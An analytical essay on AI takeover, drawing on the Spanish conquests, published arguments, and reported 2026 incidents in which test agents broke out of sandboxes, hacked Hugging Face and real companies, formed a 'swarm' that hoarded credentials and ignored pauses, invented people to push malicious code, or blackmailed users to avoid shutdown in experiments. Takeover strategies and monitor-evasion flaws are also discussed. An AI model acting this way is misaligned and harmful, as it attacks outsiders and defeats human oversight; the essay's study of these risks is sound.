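Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he held the capital of the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro took 168 soldiers into Peru in 1532 and captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized major trading ports, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against rivals who had more cannons.

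Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to better technology combined with better political judgement. The technology alone doesn't seem to him to be enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the Europeans were also unusually good at choosing allies and knowing when they could get away with breaking a promise, because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents hadn't.

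In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades more and more people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so nobody has to beat everyone at once. Suppose a region has 100 equally strong cities and a newcomer 1.5 times as strong as one of them. It fights them one at a time, and half of each defeated city's strength joins it. Ignoring losses in battle, after k victories

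newcomer's strength = 1.5 + 0.5k

strength of the remaining cities = 100 − k

At first the newcomer couldn't beat even two cities at once, but after 66 victories it is stronger than all the remaining cities together. The first 65 conquests give the cities warning, and after any of them they could still stop the newcomer by uniting.

### Whose war it was

In Mexico, many cities united against the Aztecs. According to the archaeologist David Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), Cortés's most important ally was the state of Tlaxcala, which had stayed out of the Aztec Empire for decades. Its people first fought the Spaniards, then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of experienced warriors as well as food, shelter and local knowledge. Cortés counted about 900 Spaniards for the final campaign. Kokotajlo puts the local allies at between 80,000 and 200,000, so the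 Spaniards made up about 1% of the army at most. According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, local people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role.

The Tlaxcalans also had a different idea of what they were agreeing to. Carballo explains that a dominant city in the region normally took tribute from its subjects without trying to run their politics or religion. Spain wanted direct control. The Tlaxcalans kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but they had helped install a kind of ruler they had never dealt with.

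The historian Camilla Townsend gives technology more credit. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but argues that their technology kept those allies loyal. On open ground, mounted men in steel armour almost always won. The Spaniards burned villages that resisted, while the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, could offer only a year's tax relief to those who stayed on his side. Ships mattered even more, because they could keep bringing men, horses and gunpowder. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more early the next year. The 500 local warriors in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would have had no such supply, so their probable failure doesn't show that technology mattered less than cunning.

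Cortés still came close to losing. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards died when the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove them out in 1520. Townsend thinks a European victory was inevitable anyway, because another expedition would soon have followed. People who defeated a first attempt at an AI takeover might be in a similar position if they kept building equally capable systems, although they would have been warned.

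Kokotajlo repeats the traditional story that Cortés took Moctezuma hostage soon after arriving and ruled the city through him for months. Townsend doubts it, because Cortés needed to tell his king that the emperor had submitted willingly, so that the Aztecs would legally be rebels when they fought back. She thinks Cortés imprisoned Moctezuma only around April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés. If so, Cortés is a poor precedent for an AI that controls a country through its leader, because the city revolted within weeks. Pizarro is a better precedent, because he gave orders through the captive Atahualpa for months.

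### Disease and distance

Several readers told Kokotajlo that disease was the main cause of the conquests. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. Townsend partly supports him, noting that disease weakened both the Aztecs and their local enemies. This is a good argument about the siege of Tenochtitlan but less convincing for Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the empire before Pizarro reached the emperor. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists both among the things the Spaniards exploited there.

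Disease also made it much easier for the Spanish to keep what they had won. Archaeology (1999) cites an estimate that the population of the Inca lands fell from about 12 million to 670,000 within a century, a drop of 94%.

Kokotajlo's reply to the disease objection depends heavily on Albuquerque, who had no epidemic to help him but captured ports rather than empires. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and merchants could still reach Egypt through the Red Sea, although Kokotajlo writes that he had completed a plan to control the ocean's trade by that year. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local support and especially by deferring to powerful states. A StrategyPage review of Sharman's book notes that they built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease helped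 them. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds.

That pattern suggests that slightly better weapons and a lot of cunning can win a foothold but are not enough to rule a continent. The three conquests are also famous because they succeeded. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four of them got back to Spanish territory.

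### What an AI could have in common with Cortés

An AI would probably share the Spaniards' advantage in information. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517 and sent painters to record the newcomers' numbers, but his advisers could find nothing in their records about who they were. Meanwhile, Europeans were reading printed reports about the Americas, and by July 1520 they could see Aztec treasures on display in Brussels. A model trained on human writing starts out knowing far more about people than Cortés ever knew about Mexico. But people built the model and can test copies of it before letting it act, an advantage Moctezuma never had over Cortés.

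A superintelligence could also find its opponents divided. A government that feared a rival might accept an AI's help for much the same reason that Tlaxcala accepted Spanish help. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. Most of the winning army would be local people, as in the Spanish conquests.

It's less clear what an AI's equivalent of steel and horses would be. Kokotajlo suggests better software for flying drones, intercepting missiles, attacking computers and spreading propaganda, which would run on equipment that armies already have. But the armies would have to install it, and they could get software from other AI systems too. An AI would also lack the experience that he thinks helped the Europeans so much, since no AI has conquered anything. He thinks superior intelligence might make up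 for this. That's possible, but the conquests aren't evidence for it, because the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, starts from the opposite situation, in which the AIs are very numerous. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that each AI is only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first such model can immediately run a great many. The number that could run for a year on the same computing power is

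operations used in training ÷ operations one copy needs in a year

If training takes 10^30 operations and a copy needs 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

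The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power the training takes. Jared Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. If a human-level model took 10^26 and needed as much computing power to run as in the example, the computing power used to train it could run only about 30,000 copies for a year. A big company could run more, because it has many more chips than the training would use. But Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies is far from certain, especially at the start.

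He then asks what would happen if the AIs worked together to overthrow humanity. He puts off the question of why they would want to, and admits that the scenario will feel "wacky" to some readers. The AIs would be vulnerable because people could switch off their servers, so he imagines them setting up a headquarters on property legally owned by human allies. They would have bribed, deceived or threatened these allies, or promised them good treatment once the AIs were in charge. From there the AIs could make money, design weapons and recruit more people.

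Other countries and companies would also have AI, which might keep any one group of AIs in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if all the AIs sided with one another. That is true, but it is a big assumption that they all would. In Mexico, people who shared a language and much of their culture fought on opposite sides, and AIs built by rival companies for different purposes might do the same. Karnofsky's argument is much stronger if nearly all the AIs are copies of one model.

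### Yudkowsky and Soares: losing without knowing how

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more extreme case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts human extinction rather than rule by machines. They argue that developers don't design a model's goals but train it until it behaves well, so it may end up with goals that nobody intended or knows about. They think a superintelligence with almost any such goals would find uses for the energy and materials that people need to live.

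In the book's main scenario, a company leaves a new model called Sable working on famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable secretly makes its own plans, copies itself outside the company, acquires money, and recruits people, many of whom don't know what they are working for. Later it releases an engineered disease. The survivors need AI to look for cures and replace the workers who have died, so they give it more and more control.

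Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow this story. They think you can often predict who will win without predicting how, as when a beginner plays a top chess program. That prediction works in chess because both players start with equal pieces and the program can play unlimited practice games. A new AI would start with almost no resources, and it might not be able to practise before its first serious attempt. But even a weaker version of their argument is worrying, since a defender who blocks every plan people have thought of may still have missed one.

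They also compare people to Aztecs who see a large ship for the first time and can't guess that there are guns on board. But in Townsend's account, the Aztecs understood the new weapons quickly once they had seen them. They learned to steer their canoes in zigzags so that gunners couldn't aim at them, and they lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. When they captured a cannon, they sank it in the lake because they had neither the powder nor the training to use it. Their inability to make such weapons hurt them more than any failure to understand them. An AI that had a brilliant weapon design but no factory would have the same problem.

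### Humans and chimpanzees

Elon Musk's comparison with chimpanzees, like Bostrom's with gorillas, depends on the assumption that humans dominate other apes because humans are more intelligent. Intelligence alone may not explain this dominance.

A person alone in a forest with no tools isn't obviously more powerful than a chimpanzee. People with brains much like ours have existed for something like 300,000 years, and for nearly all that time they lived in small bands and had little effect on most other species. Twelve thousand years ago there were probably only a few million of them. Our ancestors' brains hardly changed after that, but their power grew enormously because they farmed, traded, lived in larger groups and passed on what they learned.

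Human power is mostly collective, which weakens the argument that one very clever machine would soon dominate everybody. But an AI wouldn't need the 300,000 years that humans took to build up a culture. It can learn from what people have already written down, and every copy of a trained model starts with everything the original learned. If a species' power comes from collective knowledge, that is a reason to worry more about large groups of AIs and less about a single very clever one.

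The analogy is also weaker because chimpanzees didn't build humans, can't examine a human brain for signs of hostility, and have no humans on their side to help defend them. People would have built the AI, and they might be able to inspect it for signs of hostility and use other AIs to defend themselves. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help to answer the main question, which is how much these advantages would help against a system much more intelligent than its makers.

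### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to ranking species on a single scale of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because of knowledge and tools, and AI is another tool. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

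They expect AI to become much more capable, but think people can prevent it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Organisations can audit and monitor AI systems, give each one access only to what it needs, and install automatic cut-offs. Companies also tend to test a system on small jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch them quickly, the company would stop using it long before considering it for running a factory.

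Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for weaknesses and fix them before an attack, and to catch other AI systems deceiving people. Narayanan and Kapoor think this often favours the defence, since defenders can inspect their own systems from the inside.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group responds that the same reasoning would prove that no machine is larger than a person. Size can mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. They agree that controls are useful while AI is near the human level and that controls can provide extra time. But they compare using ordinary controls against a far more capable opponent to relying on a secure web connection when a foreign spy agency is after you. An intelligence service also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy, however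 good its computer security is.

This last point is a serious problem for the claim that people with AI can always match AI, which holds only if their AI is loyal and they can act on its advice fast enough. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the program's move. They think few real tasks are like this, and predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. An AI's victory in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 counts against that prediction, though it was only one tournament.

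Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy and regulation, but a conqueror would most want control of an army. Companies that test AI carefully for years in peacetime might hand decisions to it much faster if their country were losing a war. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that AI could affect the world gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies.

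Intelligence is different from power, so a clever machine wouldn't necessarily rule. But it might still gain power, as Cortés did after landing with very little of his own.

### What a takeover would need

If an AI is only moderately better than people, it probably needs many copies that act together. Even if the copies trusted one another, their messages would travel over networks that people own and can monitor. Suppose 30,000 copies are in on a plan and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving it away. The chance that none does is

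0.9999^30,000 ≈ 5%

Copies of the same model aren't independent, though. If one keeps the secret, the others probably will too, so the chance that they all keep it could be much higher. For the same reason, a researcher who got one copy to reveal the plan could probably get others to confirm it. Discovering the plan would help only if people acted on it. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble, but he expects the world to keep using them because they are so useful.

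The copies would also need money and equipment. Earning money is probably the easier part for systems that can already do highly paid work. To turn it into computing power that nobody can switch off, they would need somebody to sign the contracts, pay for the electricity and refuse to cooperate if the authorities tried to shut it down. Weapons are harder to buy than server space, and sellers check buyers more closely.

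An AI would also need people's help, at least until robots could replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But the Tlaxcalans thought they were acting in their own interests. They saw a chance to defeat an old enemy, and they were right about that part. An AI could likewise gain helpers by offering a company higher profits or a government an advantage over its neighbour, without persuading anyone that a machine should rule.

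But helpers can change their minds. In Peru, the Spaniards put Manco Inca on the throne as a puppet, but he escaped, raised an army and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He failed to retake the capital, and other native leaders kept fighting on the Spanish side. Even so, after capturing an emperor in an afternoon with 168 men, the Spaniards took another forty years, until 1572, to control the whole region.

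## AI agents and human authority in 2026

Unlike the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru, an AI might not want to rule anyone. Until 2026, most of the evidence about whether an AI would act against human authority came from stories, analogies and invented test scenarios. That year, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into real companies' systems without permission. People also shut down some of the most capable models and later restarted them.

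### Agents that left their tests

Most of the incidents began in cybersecurity tests. A tester hides a piece of information, called a flag, on a simulated network and tells an agent to break in and fetch it. To find out what a model could do for a criminal, testers switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. These agents were told to attack something, but they also attacked things nobody had asked them to.

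The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July. Agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, were looking for the answers to their test. They got past the controls that kept them off the internet, broke into parts of the company's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

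The agents were supposed to work separately, but since May they had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The managers who handled an outage of that service in early July didn't know what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's security staff got their first useful alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents also left messages on a wiki in May and June, and put up backup pages when a moderator started deleting the originals.

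Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them gave the model a way into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It knew the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then realised that the internet was real and stopped. Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points.

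The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on to see what the models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had started three days earlier.

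The programmer Simon Willison found none of this surprising, since AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the filters that block dangerous requests. He has a point about the filters, but they are separate from the model, and turning them off shouldn't make it willing to deceive strangers.

Similar things happened outside hacking tests. Thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes the company's account of a model that had orders to post its results only on Slack, the office messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on a public website, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there too. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent was trying to find a blogger from a few biographical clues. It got round its internet restrictions, checked that it could reach a public chatbot by asking it for the capital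 of France, and then sent it 18 more questions.

### Breaking in on request

The agents in those incidents went beyond their orders. A separate test, which AISI reported on 1 December, shows how much the newest models can do when following orders. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

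GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 5%). Experts had expected the test to last into the next year, so even a 78% success rate would be remarkable.

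The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems were watching the network and responding. A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without any login details. The network was small and had no real users. In comments printed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

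The models had no internet access in this test, and they did what the testers wanted. The test is strong evidence that AI could give someone dangerous power over computer networks, but a government or a criminal gang could hold that power just as easily as the AI itself.

### Pauses and a forced withdrawal

People stopped leading models at least three times in 2026. The first was on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models, over national security concerns. Anthropic had to suspend access to both until 1 July. Kumari notes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos then came back only for a limited group of approved organisations.

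In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also now requires staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

The first public test of that rule came in September, when the agent reached the outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

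During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack its containment. The agents escaped from restricted environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate that they shouldn't have had. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It has since trained its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Earlier in the year, a review by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

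So human authority worked in 2026, though slowly. A government gave an order to the company that controlled the computers, and two of the world's most capable models went out of service for 19 days. Neither model is known to have done anything to prevent this. Mythos could invent fake people to get code accepted, but it couldn't control whether Anthropic kept its servers on.

This kind of authority depends on knowing where the model is. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy, so no government can recall them all. In a comparison summarised on its blog, AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra at breaking into networks could be available by about the middle of 2027.

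### Would an AI want power?

An agent that breaks into a server to get a test answer has a much smaller aim than ruling the world. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that small and large aims can lead to the same behaviour, an idea Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and time help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would therefore have a reason to acquire more computers and resist being turned off, even though it had no goal of ruling people.

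A simple model shows why most goals might give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first for only one goal in ten. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many situations, the best plan for most possible goals keeps options open.

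Developers train a model to be useful and to accept correction. The training is imperfect, but it makes some goals far more likely than others, so the model's goals aren't random. Turner has also warned against applying the theorems to real neural networks, because the theorems describe perfect planners, which training doesn't produce. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that even if goals were chosen at random, agents would tend to keep their goals, leave less to chance and have more choices later, but would have no general tendency to gather resources or stay alive. He concluded that the argument gives only weak support to Bostrom's fears.

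Seizing power is also risky. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task by ordinary means and would have a 99% chance if it first gained control of much more equipment. If a failed attempt means shutdown, the attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is above

0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 91%

An agent with a nearly hopeless task has much less to lose. If ordinary means would work only 1% of the time, the threshold falls to about 1%.

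The events at OpenAI fit this pattern well. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. AISI's agents also faced a very hard challenge, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also saw the behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The calculation is also worrying, since a machine might behave well only because an attempt to gain power would probably fail, and then behave differently once it was capable enough to succeed.

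### What the agents seem to have been after

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The agents at OpenAI are harder to classify. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to what they called the "swarm" or the "collective". This is the clearest case of power-seeking in the 2026 record, and roughly what Omohundro would have predicted.

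The swarm was poorly coordinated. Its members got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Most already had the correct flag for their task, but had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so days of attacks on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores. One agent recognised that it shouldn't attack an outside company and held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

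The agents' own explanations are poor evidence of their motives. When AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident many times and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. When it was wrong about whether a target was real, it always mistook a real target for a simulated one. In Anthropic's separate incident, Mythos stopped only after researchers made the evidence unmistakable.

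Mythos 5 seems to be an unusually bad case. When Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from one point in the record, Kumari reports, Mythos went ahead 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. In a simulation of the earlier Anthropic incident, Mythos took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer Claude models did so in about 30%. But newer models don't always behave better. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

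Researchers have also tested models for disloyalty. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall experiments from 2025 in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were invented, but the experiments show that a model can behave as Omohundro described. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

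The incidents look much more like reckless pursuit of assigned tasks than a wish to rule. Each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of work on a single exercise. To rule, an agent would have to keep power after the exercise ended, and none of these agents is known to have tried. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that takes control of a power station to finish a task is dangerous whether or not it wants to keep control afterwards.

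### The argument from the halting problem

Some people think that no amount of testing can help, because controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known argument for this view. It starts from Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, in every case, whether another program will finish or run forever.

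To see why, suppose somebody had written such a program, called Halts. We could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Halts on its own code. Contrary runs forever if Halts predicts that it will finish, and finishes if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Now suppose that somebody has a program that can tell whether any other program will ever harm people. Take any harmless program T and build a new one with two steps:

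1. Run T.
2. When T finishes, harm people.

The new program does harm only if T finishes. A perfect harm detector can't exist, because we could use it to determine whether T finishes for every T, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. It applies just as well to programs a few lines long, and airlines use software despite it. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but an engineer needs the answer for only one program and can choose which one to build. A program that prints the number 7 and stops, for example, is obviously harmless. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. Turing's theorem also allows a cautious checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe,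 though such a checker would reject many harmless programs.

Real computers also have limited memory, and a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. The halting problem can therefore be solved in principle for such a machine, but this has no practical use because the limit for even a single kilobyte of memory is around 10^2,400 steps.

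The practical difficulty is bigger than the theoretical one. A proof checker such as Lean needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody knows how to write "this will not harm people" as one. Programmers also designed the seL4 kernel so that it could be verified, whereas a large neural network is an enormous collection of numbers produced by training. AI systems that can write millions of lines of proof may make verification far easier, but people would still have to decide what to verify.

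People can sometimes control an AI agent without predicting its behavior. OpenAI stopped its agent in September without being able to prove what it would do next. This approach works as long as people notice the problem in time and can repair the damage already done.

### Handing over the decisions

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how people could also lose control without any agent disobeying. Like Binder, they worry about governments that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers, and they extend this worry to companies and culture, which serve human interests partly because they need human workers and audiences. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and institutions that refuse may lose to competitors.

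The changes could reinforce one another. A company with hardly any human staff could use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it, and AI-made media could change what voters ask for. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and a government that got this money from automated companies instead would have much less to fear from a strike.

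Officials could also come to defer to AI on individual decisions. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 98% of cases, and an official who can't reliably spot its mistakes overrules it in ten cases on instinct. On average, 9.8 of those ten recommendations would have been right. The official still has the legal power to overrule the AI, but using it would almost always do harm, and the public might reasonably prefer an official who never did. I. J. Good foresaw this kind of influence in 1962.

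If AI systems are obedient, voters could ask them to read every bill, expose every lobbyist and warn them when they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a person can understand the problem and still have too much to lose by acting alone. A firm that keeps its human managers on principle, for example, may go bankrupt. Governments can overcome this kind of problem with laws that bind everyone, as they did with child labour, but only while voters still control the government. Rival countries would also have to adopt similar laws or be kept from gaining too much by refusing.

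Governments probably also have reasons to listen to people besides needing them. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. Norway earns a large part of its revenue from oil and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and many countries that found oil before building such institutions have been much less democratic. This suggests that people would do better to settle who controls automated wealth before most of it exists.

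Even if the whole process happened, humanity could lose control without a machine becoming sovereign. Authority could end up spread across thousands of companies, ministries and AI systems, none of which could make the final decision.

In June 2026 the US government withdrew two leading AI models and daily life continued, which showed that people could still take their authority back. Such a withdrawal would be much harder to order if hospitals, banks and power grids couldn't run without those models.

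Anthropic already depended on AI to help oversee its AI models. When it looked for further incidents, it searched about 481 million records of its models at work, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. At a minute per record, that review would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 77 people. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, they accepted its argument that its surroundings were simulated.
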